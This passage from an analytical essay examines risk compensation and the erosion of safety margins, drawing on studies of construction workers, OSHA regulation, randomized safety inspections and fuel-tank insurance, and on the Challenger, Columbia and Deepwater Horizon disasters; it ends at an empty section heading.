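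A study of small construction firms in the Italian province of Trento also suggests that management matters more than workers' willingness to take risks. In *Effects of Individual Risk Attitude, Safety Climate, and Affective Commitment*, Soraperra, Savadori and colleagues (2015) analysed answers from 71 young men attending compulsory safety courses. The men reported how closely they followed safety procedures and how much they thought their firm cared about safety (its "safety climate"). They also played two games for real money, which measured their willingness to take risks.

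In one game, the player pumped up a virtual balloon, earning one cent per pump but losing that balloon's money if it burst. In the other, he operated an imaginary hydraulic press. He earned 5 euros if he followed the safety procedures and 10 if he skipped them, but nothing if skipping them led to an accident. The chance of an accident started at zero and rose by three percentage points a round, reaching 60 percent in the 21st. A player who cared only about his average winnings would have skipped the procedures in the first 17 rounds. The men skipped them in only about eight or nine, so most were fairly cautious when they could see the odds.

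Men who thought their firm cared about safety reported following procedures more closely (a correlation of 0.51). Safety climate, the perceived nuisance of safety equipment and several background factors together explained 41 percent of the variation in reported compliance. Adding the two measures of risk attitude, willingness to gamble on the balloon and on the press, raised this to 42 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

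That counts against any theory in which each worker has a personal level of acceptable risk, but it's far from a refutation. The sample was small, and scores in the two games barely correlated with each other, so at least one of them may be a poor measure of risk-taking on a building site. The men also rated both their firm and their own behavior, and a man who likes his job may rate both generously. Mohammadhasanzadeh did find that thrill-seekers and people with a high tolerance for risk were more prone to compensate on the simulated roof. The findings are compatible, since a person's temperament could affect how he responds to a new guardrail without affecting how well he normally follows rules. Soraperra and colleagues didn't give anyone new protection, so they couldn't observe that response.

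### Viscusi's careless workers

In *Safety Practices, Firm Culture, and Workplace Injuries*, Butler and Park (2005) describe accidents as a by-product of production. A firm can sometimes produce more by removing the guards from its machines or the rails from its catwalks, though they think the cost of the accidents usually outweighs the gain. Trammell's model includes the same trade-off, and in it better safety leads the firm to increase output.

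Higher output after a safety improvement doesn't prove that a firm has offset the gain by taking more risk. In an example from Butler and Park, building workers show their managers that they can assemble a wall flat on the ground instead of upright. This method is safer and quicker, so the firm can build more walls without accepting more danger per wall.

The best-known economic argument about offsets in the workplace concerns the workers. In *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (1979), the economist W. Kip Viscusi analysed what happens when a government fines employers for unsafe conditions. Higher expected fines lead employers to invest more in safety. But workers also protect themselves, for example by keeping their hands clear of a machine or clipping on a harness, and this takes time and effort. As in Hoy and Polborn's model, workers take less care if the employer's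 investment makes care less worthwhile, and injuries could even rise.

Suppose an injury costs a worker $10,000 and being careful costs him $300 a year in effort and lost piecework. Without a guard on his machine, his yearly chance of injury is 2 percent if he is careful and 6 percent if he isn't. Being careful saves him an average of $400 a year (4 percent of $10,000), so he is careful. A guard that halves both chances cuts that saving to $200, so he stops being careful, and his chance of injury rises from 2 to 3 percent. If he had stayed careful, it would have fallen to 1 percent. His carelessness adds 2 percentage points, twice what the guard would have removed, so the offset is 200 percent.

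If a better guard cuts both chances to a quarter of their original level, the worker is still careless, but his chance of injury is 1.5 percent and the offset is 67 percent. A worker for whom care costs only $50 a year stays careful with either guard and offsets nothing. Viscusi's argument therefore shows that workers could cancel the gains from a safety rule, but not how often they do.

Viscusi also looked at industry data on injuries and safety investment from 1972 to 1975, soon after the United States created its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He found no significant effect of the agency on either. If employers hadn't spent noticeably more on safety, workers had little new protection to respond to. Weak enforcement therefore explains the figures at least as well as careless workers do, although people sometimes treat them as evidence of a full offset. In a 1986 follow-up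 with data up to 1983, Viscusi did find a modest reduction in injuries.

### Inspections chosen at random

Industry averages can't show what would have happened without the regulator, and inspectors often visit workplaces because something has gone wrong there. To avoid these problems, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied random inspections in California in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). They compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but weren't chosen.

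Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Levine and his colleagues found no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival.

The injury figures came from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and part of lost wages after an accident at work. Claims are an imperfect measure of injuries. Butler and Park point out that the terms of the insurance affect who claims. In Minnesota, injured workers get nothing for lost wages in the first three days and two-thirds of their wages after that, so workers lose less pay by reporting an injury if their firm covers those three days with sick pay. Inspected employers might also have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. But that would mostly have reduced minor claims, since serious injuries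 such as a crushed hand are hard to hide. Costs would then have fallen by a smaller percentage than claims, whereas in California they fell by a larger one.

If inspections made employers install protection, the results are strong evidence that workers and managers did not, on average, fully offset it by taking more risk, because the workplaces still ended up with fewer injuries. Sales and employment figures also show no sign that firms used the extra safety to expand.

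The study doesn't show how large the offset was, because nobody estimated how many injuries the corrections would have prevented if conduct had stayed the same. If they would have prevented 9.4 percent of injuries, there was no offset, but if the figure is 19 percent, employers and workers together offset about half the gain. An inspection also reminds the employer that the regulator may come back, which gives managers a reason to be careful just as the new equipment gives them a reason to relax. A factory owner who would have sped up the line after fitting guards voluntarily might keep its speed unchanged after an inspection.

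The same three economists later studied federal inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), again using a programme that had assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9 percent. This is similar to the Californian figure, so the first result is less likely to have been a fluke, but the later study has the same limits as a measure of the offset.

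Other recent work shows more directly that employers trade safety for production. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2022), Kerwin Kofi Charles, Matthew Johnson and two co-authors studied how changes in world prices affected safety at American metal mines. Higher prices gave owners more money to spend on safety, but also made each hour of lost production more expensive. The second effect was stronger, and injury rates and violations of safety rules went up. When a price change increased only a mine's cash flow, injuries fell.

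Trammell's model predicts the rise in injuries. A higher metal price makes each ton worth more compared with what the firm would keep by staying idle, so the firm accepts more risk to produce it. The mines hadn't become safer beforehand, so this isn't risk compensation, but it shows that some employers have the motive for it. They were limiting production for the sake of safety, and produced more dangerously once the reward was high enough. A safeguard that made production less risky might have a similar effect, but these data can't confirm that.

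### Who pays when a fuel tank leaks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which corrode and leak into groundwater. American law requires tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Many states set up guarantee funds to cover the bill, and usually charged owners fees that had little to do with how likely their tanks were to leak. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in the 1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old and leak-prone tanks.

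Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared tanks under the two systems in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), using 14 years of records from individual sites. They estimate that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, avoiding over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage.

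Yin and his colleagues found that private insurance worked by giving owners a reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. Suppose an old tank has a 5 percent chance a year of a leak that costs $100,000 to clean up, and a new one has a 1 percent chance. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, an insurer that prices by risk will charge about $5,000 a year for the old tank and $1,000 for the new one, so the owner saves $4,000 a year on insurance by replacing the tank. Under a fund that charges everyone the same, replacing it saves him nothing on his cover, so he has little financial reason to act before it leaks.

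These businesses took less care of their tanks when a state fund covered the cost of leaks. This is moral hazard rather than risk compensation, because the fund changes who pays for a leak without making leaks less likely or less harmful. A legal limit on what an oil company owes after a spill raises the same problem.

The 20 percent measures how much damage badly priced protection had been doing. It doesn't measure an offset, because a guarantee fund isn't expected to improve safety. It also includes the effect of owners closing tanks, which reduces leaks by leaving fewer tanks in use.

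An example of risk compensation would be a petrol station owner who pays for every clean-up himself, fits a reliable leak detector, and then leaves an ageing tank in the ground for another ten years because he expects to catch any leak early.

The tank study is still useful evidence about firms because it shows owners changing expensive, long-term decisions about equipment when the financial consequences of an accident change, as Trammell's model assumes. Many petrol stations are small businesses where one person makes the decision and pays the premium. The response could be weaker in a large company, where the manager who looks after the tanks may never see the insurance bill.

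### Separating the employer's response from the workers'

Even a good estimate of the total offset in a factory would not show who caused it. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and fits guards that should reduce them to 60. Workers become a little careless, which raises injuries per item produced by 10 percent, or to 66 a year at the old output. The manager then increases production by 20 percent because the guards are in place, which raises the total to about 79. Together these changes offset 48 percent of the expected reduction in yearly injuries, while the workers' carelessness alone would have offset 15 percent. Someone who had only the injury figures might blame the workers for the whole offset.

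The division is less clear in practice. If the manager increases production by setting a tighter quota, the quota itself may make the workers careless, as the Sydney interviews suggest. The roofing experiments avoid this difficulty because they had no employer, but for the same reason they don't show how a roofing company would respond to safer roofs.

The inspection studies make it unlikely that employers and workers together usually fully offset the safety improvements that a regulator forces on them. Employers may still offset some of the improvement, or none of it. None of these studies documented a manager raising a quota, cutting a crew or accepting a more dangerous contract because a new safeguard had made the work safer.

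Firms already hold most of the records that would show whether they take more risk after installing a safety device: the installation date, the quota and staffing before and after, the jobs they turned down, and the injuries per hour worked. A company with many similar plants could install the device at a randomly chosen half of them first and compare what managers in the two groups did next. It would need to tell the managers honestly how well the device worked, and avoid sending inspectors to the chosen plants around the time of installation.

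## The Space Shuttle and the slow loss of safety margins

After each Space Shuttle flight, NASA engineers inspected the recovered rocket boosters, recorded what had gone wrong and explained why the next flight could go ahead. Factories rarely publish records of this kind. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, traces the decisions behind the disaster back to the 1970s. In most cases, managers gradually came to accept damage because earlier flights had survived it. At a few points, though, they relied on an extra layer of protection to justify flying, which is closer to risk compensation.

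### A seal with a backup

The Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in steel sections. Workers connected the sections at "field joints", and another joint attached the nozzle. In each field joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, kept the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. Thiokol based the design on the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had only one ring per joint, so the second ring seemed to make the Shuttle's joints safer.

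In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Engineers had expected the joint to tighten, but it opened slightly. Later tests showed that the joint's second ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted the measurements. It fitted larger rings and thicker spacers but kept the basic joint design.

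NASA at first classified the joint as having a backup. Marshall withdrew that classification in December 1982, after accepting that the second ring might not seal once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. NASA now officially recognized that the failure of one ring could kill the crew. Its rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, days before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

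### What the reviews accepted

Before every launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews that started with the contractor and ended at headquarters. The table lists the main cases of ring damage and how managers treated them in the reviews that followed. Depths are in thousandths of an inch.

| Flight | Damage | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint, 53 | No mention |
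| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint, 40; nozzle, 39 | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint, 28; nozzle, 46; first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Field joint, 38; gas past two field-joint rings; heat on a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle, 171; primary ring never sealed; backup ring, 32 | "Closed" after a change to the leak check |
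| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle, 64 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle, 75; gas past two field-joint rings | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Nozzle, 39 | No anomalies reported to headquarters |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed at three times the motor's pressure. That left a margin of less than 6 percent, and neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood the erosion process. On this basis, managers recommended flying and accepting some erosion.

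After 51-C, Thiokol gave Marshall an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The version that reached headquarters was much shorter and left temperature out. It justified the risk partly by citing "redundancy", meaning the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying on two years earlier.

On flight 51-B the erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only if the first ring had sealed, and this one never had. He imposed a launch constraint, a formal instruction to deal with a problem before flying again, and then waived it for every later flight. According to the Rogers Commission, no one told headquarters about the constraint in the readiness reviews.

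His reason for continuing was a stricter leak check. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA had been raising the pressure. But the higher pressure also made holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them and burned the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle joints went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there went from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. The check itself did the harm, and would have done so even if everyone's conduct had stayed the same, so the damage figures alone don't show that people became careless after a safety improvement.

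Managers came to accept a wider range of damage, although the damage itself didn't get steadily worse. The deepest erosion in a field joint, the type that failed on Challenger, occurred on the second flight, and two flights in late 1984 had no erosion. By late 1985, managers were comparing each new case with the worst so far. Under that rule, they would always accept lesser damage, and if the Shuttle returned safely with worse damage, that became the standard for the next flight.

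Some engineers objected. In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could cause "loss of human life", and the company set up a task force to redesign it. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the redesign should speed up but that it was safe to keep flying.

### The cold launch

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The joint was at about 31°F the next morning.

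The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

Stan Graves, chief engineer for the Shuttle's booster motors from 1995 to 2005, is less sure in *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020) that the managers should have seen a pattern. He separates rings that had sealed and then eroded from rings that had let gas past. The engineers' models of erosion did not include temperature, and only four field joints had let gas past, two at 53°F and two at 75°F. He adds that the engineers had called the joint safe for over four years and had done little work on the effects of cold. This is a fair defence against the charge that the managers ignored an obvious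 warning. But the launch failed even their own lenient standard, which was to justify flights by past experience. They had no experience of launching at 31°F, and Thiokol's ground tests of the motors at 40°F were considerably warmer.

### Foam on Columbia

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During launch, a 1.7-pound piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing, and the damaged heat shield failed on re-entry. Foam had come off the same part of the tank before, most recently on STS-112 the previous autumn.

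Graves attended the readiness review for the following flight, STS-113. The manager responsible for the tank described three earlier losses of this foam, although NASA knew of five. When the head of safety at headquarters began asking questions, someone told him that the official hazard analysis already listed foam loss as an accepted risk, and he stopped asking. Graves answered "Go" like everyone else. In the corridor afterwards, he told a NASA manager the presentation had been terrible, and the manager replied that they had to trust other teams to do their jobs.

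Polling everyone at a review nearly gives each person a veto, but that offers little protection if the most cautious person voices concerns only after the meeting.

### Explaining the loss of margin

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call this gradual loss of safety margins fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, because engineers tend to add safety margins and managers look for savings. When nothing goes wrong, both groups become more confident, and the margin starts to look wasteful. They trim it, succeed again and trim further. Each cut lowers the chance of success, and the cuts continue until something serious fails.

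Suppose a bracket can hold 3 tonnes and usually carries 1. After each good year, the firm saves money by making the bracket 10 percent weaker. A rare storm would put 1.5 tonnes on it. After six cuts the bracket can hold about 1.6 tonnes and would survive the storm, but after a seventh it can hold only about 1.4. Both versions would hold in an ordinary year, so the firm learns nothing from its good years about the margin it is removing.

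The weak point in this account is the claim that fine-tuning continues until disaster, because organizations sometimes restore a margin first. NASA ordered steel for an improved joint in July 1985, while it was still flying with the old one, and Graves thinks the changes would have been in use by mid-1986.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, puts more weight on how people interpreted the damage. She coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way NASA's engineers repeatedly found something the design didn't allow, analysed it, judged it acceptable and treated it as normal. The warnings were easy to misread. An undamaged flight might follow a damaged one, which suggested that the problem was solved. Some damage seemed too unusual to recur, and frequent damage came to look like proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

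Vaughan also argues that nobody needed to hide anything. Senior officials depended on the project teams for their information, so they tended to confirm the teams' analysis when they reviewed it. People followed the rules, and NASA grounded the Shuttle for faults it regarded as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. This is hard to reconcile with the view that managers were reckless. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, but someone playing Russian roulette knows the odds. In Vaughan's account, NASA overestimated its level of safety, which is S in Trammell's model, and raised its estimate each time a Shuttle returned safely.

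Two general models of work also fit the Shuttle. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as bounded by financial failure, unbearable workload, and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from the first boundary and employees push it away from the second, so it tends to move towards the third. In a system with several layers of protection, people may cross a safe limit without noticing, because the remaining layers prevent an accident. On the Shuttle, a burned first O-ring did not cause an accident as long as the second one held.

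James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed in the same year that organizations balance production against protection. Too much protection can bankrupt them, and too little can lead to catastrophe. They tend to drift, letting protection slip after a long period without accidents. Reason also thought that organizations often turn better protection into more production. His examples include the Davy lamp, which burned without igniting the gas in coal mines. Mine owners used it to work seams that had been too dangerous, and explosions increased. That would be risk compensation by employers, though a growing coal industry would also have had more explosions simply because it had more miners underground.

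All four accounts assume that people infer too much from a period without accidents. The 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger proved little about the vehicle's safety. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* points out that two losses in 113 flights is close to the roughly 2 percent failure rate of even the most reliable rockets. If 2 percent was the true rate from the beginning, NASA had a 62 percent chance of completing those 24 flights without a disaster. At that rate, even a rocket programme with perfect discipline might have lost a vehicle, so drift may not fully explain the losses.

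Counts of minor accidents can also mislead. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991 in which lower incident rates went with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). Dangerous workplaces may have reported fewer of their minor accidents. Even then, a manager who relied on the low count would have thought the workplace safer than it was.

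### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a success. In one study from their 2008 paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck had kept from being a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. If real employers judge people this way, a manager who cuts a safety margin and gets lucky would not be penalized for it.

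In other experiments, participants made decisions about a simulated space mission that faced a hazard. One group received information about failures, and another received the same information plus an account of past near misses. The second group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, as Dillon and Tinsley had predicted.

This reaction can be reasonable, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is survivable. Suppose engineers think a joint is equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound joint comes back damaged on 5 percent of flights and destroys the vehicle on 0.1 percent. A weak one comes back damaged on 50 percent and destroys the vehicle on 5 percent. Before a flight, the engineers should put the chance of disaster at about 2.6 percent. If the vehicle returns with a damaged joint, the joint is ten times as likely to be weak as sound, and their estimate for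 the next flight should rise to about 4.6 percent. If they record only that the vehicle returned, the estimate falls to 2.5 percent. NASA did record the damage, but its managers often concluded that the risk had fallen, as if they knew only that the vehicle had returned.

How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios in which hurricanes threatened a house or a cruise, or a storm threatened an oil rig. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. An organization could apply this by, for example, requiring teams to report how close a damaged part came to failing.

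These experiments support the psychological explanation for drift, but they did not give participants a safer spacecraft or a better storm shelter, so they do not show how the same people would have responded to a real safeguard. The participants also did not face a launch schedule.

### From Apollo to the Shuttle

In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), NASA engineer Harry Jones argues that overconfidence from success in one programme carried over to the next. He writes that early planners of the Apollo moon landings calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. That estimate, and a 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test, led to an extraordinary effort to reduce risk. NASA then landed on the Moon six times without losing anyone in space. Many at the agency concluded that the statistics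 had been too pessimistic and that careful engineering could overcome the danger.

The Shuttle's designers accepted risks that Apollo's designers had avoided. They put the crew beside the fuel tank instead of above it, used fragile tiles as a heat shield, and provided no launch abort system or means of escape. In a study for NASA, a contractor estimated the failure rate of solid boosters at about 1 in 40, but the NASA official who had commissioned the study decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Later estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle were around 1 in 100 per flight.

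The Shuttle's design probably did lead to crew deaths. Challenger's cabin hit the ocean two minutes and 45 seconds after the breakup, so an escape system might have saved some of the crew. The foam that broke off the tank and struck Columbia could not have hit a capsule sitting on top of the tank.

It is less certain that Apollo's success caused those choices. Jones himself also attributes them to the Shuttle's weak support in Congress and NASA's need to promise a cheap vehicle that would fly often. Leaving out the escape system saved money and weight. He says NASA abandoned numerical risk analysis during Apollo because its administrator feared the effect on public opinion, so the landings can't have caused that decision. The officials he quotes as dismissing statistics were discussing how to judge reliability, not why the Shuttle should do without an escape system. Overconfidence may have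 made the savings easier to accept, but the need for savings could have produced the same design on its own.

### Where NASA compensated and where it drifted

The O-ring decisions fail the first of the three tests for risk compensation, because for most of the period no safeguard had made the joint safer. The same is true of the decisions about foam. Managers grew more confident because the Shuttle kept returning safely.

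The backup ring comes closest to passing. It provided some protection, holding on 51-B when the first ring failed, and managers cited redundancy when they accepted damage to the first ring. But the backup had been there since the first flight, and nobody knows whether managers would have grounded a Shuttle with single rings. Nobody measured how much their decisions offset the backup's benefit. The design also lacked the tight insulation that protected Titan's single ring, but the Rogers Commission doesn't report that Thiokol left it out because there was a second ring.

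The stricter leak check of 1985 only partly fits the pattern of offsetting a safety gain with more risk. Managers used it to justify continuing to fly, but they had already been flying with damaged O-rings, and after flight 51-B they kept to a schedule that was already crowded. After its own inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed NASA's drive for 24 flights a year for much of the pressure to keep flying. NASA launched 11 Shuttles in roughly the 12 months ending with Challenger, but nothing suggests that it set that pace because the boosters had become safer.

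Apollo's habits of open argument and attention to detail improved safety, and giving up an escape system on the Shuttle because of them would count as risk compensation. But Jones reports that NASA had lost this safety culture before the Shuttle flew. If the designers were relying on it, they gave up the escape system in exchange for a protection that NASA then failed to keep.

The Shuttle's clearest safety improvement was the redesign of its booster joint after Challenger. If NASA had compensated by taking more risk, it would probably have launched more often or scrutinized the boosters less. Instead, it usually launched four to six times a year, and no booster failed in the remaining 110 flights. Budgets and new policies also kept the launch rate down, so this is only weak evidence against compensation. Scrutiny seems to have increased. Graves recalls that he perhaps spent more time answering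 questions at the final readiness reviews than anyone else, and that the chair of the mission management team distrusted solid rockets on crewed vehicles.

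## Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

NASA's managers sometimes excused damage to one O-ring by pointing to the second. A deepwater oil well has more layers of protection than a booster joint, so its drillers have more backups to point to. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. The rig sank two days later, and closing the well took 87 days. BP held the lease, designed the well, and hired the rig and crew from Transocean. Halliburton did the cementing.

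### The barriers in a deepwater well

Oil and gas deep below the seabed are under high pressure and will rush up any open hole. A drilling crew holds them back with mud, a heavy fluid pumped down the drill pipe and back up to the rig. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well. Drillers call this a kick, and a kick that the crew fails to control becomes a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away.

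As the hole gets deeper, the crew lines it with steel casing, then pumps cement down the inside of the casing and back up around the outside to seal the gap between steel and rock. Nobody can see cement three miles down, so engineers judge it from pressures and volumes. In a negative-pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything flows in. Contractors can also run a cement evaluation log, which uses sound to check whether the cement has bonded to the casing.

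The blowout preventer is a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. Some of its valves close around the drill pipe, and one, the blind shear ram, can cut through the pipe and seal the well. The preventer works best if the crew notices early that there is a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well. Gas at Macondo could expand more than a hundredfold between the seabed and the rig, so a small kick could become unmanageable within minutes.

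### The last days of the Macondo well

*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reconstructs the decisions. On 9 April the drilling mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the well. The crew plugged the cracks, and BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. From then on its engineers worried mainly about cracking the rock again.

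They therefore chose a cement job that would put little pressure on the rock. The crew first circulated about 350 barrels of mud, although fully cleaning the well would have taken 2,760. It then pumped the cement slowly and used only about 60 barrels. The cement was meant to reach 500 feet above the highest oil and gas, which satisfied the government's rule but was half the distance that BP's own guidelines called for. Halliburton also lightened the cement with nitrogen bubbles, although three of its four laboratory tests suggested that the foam would be unstable. Halliburton may not have had the fourth result when it pumped the cement.

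These choices lowered the risk of cracking the rock but raised the risk of a bad seal. They were not a response to any new safeguard.

BP also had to decide how many centralizers to use. These devices hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP had six of the type it preferred, but a Halliburton engineer's computer model showed that six were too few. A manager had 15 more flown out. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they were the wrong design, might come off inside the well and would take ten hours to install, and BP used only the original six.

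The crew finished pumping the cement early on 20 April. None of the fluid had leaked into the rock, so BP declared the job a success and sent home the contractors who were waiting to run a cement evaluation log. But the cement could have gone to the wrong place or failed to set even if no fluid leaked.

BP was now preparing to hand the well over to a smaller, cheaper rig. It planned to replace the mud in the top 3,300 feet of the well, and in the pipe between the seabed and the rig, with much lighter seawater. It would set a second cement plug only after that. While the crew removed the mud, the blowout preventer would be open, and the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier inside the casing.

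The crew first ran a negative-pressure test, releasing the pressure in the drill pipe three times. It should have stayed at zero, but it rose again each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the BP supervisors, a senior Transocean driller blamed the "bladder effect", meaning that heavy mud above a rubber seal was pressing on the fluid below. The crew repeated the test on a different pipe, which showed no flow, while the pressure in the drill pipe stayed at 1,400. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but the crew declared the test a success at 8 p.m.

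From about 9 p.m. the pressure readings showed several signs of a kick, but no one recognized it until mud burst onto the rig floor at about 9:40. The crew then closed some of the valves on the blowout preventer, but gas had already risen above it, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

After the explosion, the blind shear ram should have closed automatically, but it did not seal the well. Tests later showed low batteries in one of its two control units and a faulty valve in the other. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, concluded in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that the drill pipe had buckled, probably in the first minutes of the blowout. *Drilling Contractor*, a trade magazine, described this as a mechanism the industry was largely unaware of.

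### Relying on the other barriers

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins compares these failures to falling dominoes. His book *Disastrous Decisions*, published in Portuguese as *Decisões desastrosas* (2022), starts from the principle of defence in depth, which holds that a company should have several barriers because any one of them can fail. Drillers usually try to keep at least two physical barriers in place. But in the film *Falling dominos of Macondo*, Hopkins explains that the barriers did not operate independently. Once BP's team trusted the cement, it saw no need for the log. The crew expected the pressure test to confirm that the well was sound, and after the test it paid less attention to signs of a kick. Future Media Training's *Defence in Depth*, which introduces one of his training films, says more generally that a company has given up defence in depth if it treats a test as redundant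 because it trusts an earlier defence.

Suppose the cement fails in one well in ten. Alert crews miss the failure in one pressure test in ten, overlook the resulting kick one time in ten, and fail to close the blowout preventer in time one time in ten. If these failures are independent, there is one blowout in 10,000 wells. Now suppose that confidence in the cement makes crews less alert, and each of their three failure rates rises to one in two. There is then one blowout in 80 wells, 125 times as many. The later barriers still prevent most of the blowouts that bad cement alone would cause, so only about 12 percent of their safety gain is offset. A small offset can leave a well far more dangerous than its designers calculated.

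Transocean had a similar incident on another rig before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In December 2009, a crew in the North Sea tested the only barrier in a well, declared it sound and began replacing the mud with seawater. The barrier failed and mud burst onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. In an internal presentation, Transocean said that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew's perception of risk. It sent a warning to some of its North Sea rigs on 14 April 2010, but told the National Commission that neither the warning nor the presentation had reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

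This is good evidence that people trusted a barrier because they thought it had passed a test. It is weaker evidence on whether they took risks because they had a backup. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* makes the stronger claim that people took risks with every barrier partly because they assumed the others would catch any problem. If BP accepted a weaker cement job because the blowout preventer made a mistake less dangerous, that would be risk compensation. The table lists the decisions that could show this, based on the National Commission's account. The last column is partly inferred from what people wrote and did.

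| Decision | Recorded reason | Apparent reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Six centralizers instead of 21 | Others might come off in the well; ten hours to install | Repairing the cement later |
| No cement evaluation log | No fluid lost during cementing | The cement |
| Second plug 3,300 feet below the seabed | Protecting a device that locks the casing down | A longer plug |
| Mud removed before setting the plug | No clear reason found | The cement and the pressure test |
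| Returning fluid sent overboard, past a flow meter | Disposing of leftover fluid | The pressure test |

Nobody in this record cites the blowout preventer as a reason for a decision. It may still have influenced decisions, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. But every deepwater rig had a blowout preventer, so we can't compare BP's team with a similar team that lacked one. The case therefore fails the second of the three tests for risk compensation, which requires evidence that a safeguard changed a decision.

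Two of the decisions come closer to offsetting a safety gain with more risk. In an email about the centralizers, the BP engineer Brett Cocales wrote that the team would "probably be fine" and that he would rather repair a bad cement job than have the casing get stuck. He accepted a higher chance of bad cement because he thought BP could fix it. That is sensible if someone checks the cement, but four days later BP cancelled the log that would have checked it, and then misread the pressure test. Repairing cement was also not a new option, and Guide had other objections to the extra centralizers.

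In the other, BP used an added safeguard to get permission for something riskier. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, normally allowed plugs no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to put its plug at 3,300 feet and offered to make it longer to compensate. An official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. A longer plug could help once in place, but the greatest danger came earlier, when the crew removed the mud before setting the plug. The safeguard did not cause the risk, since BP had thought of the deeper plug first and offered the extra length to justify it. The exchange still shows how a regulator can give up one protection for another that works at a different time.

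### Time, training and liability

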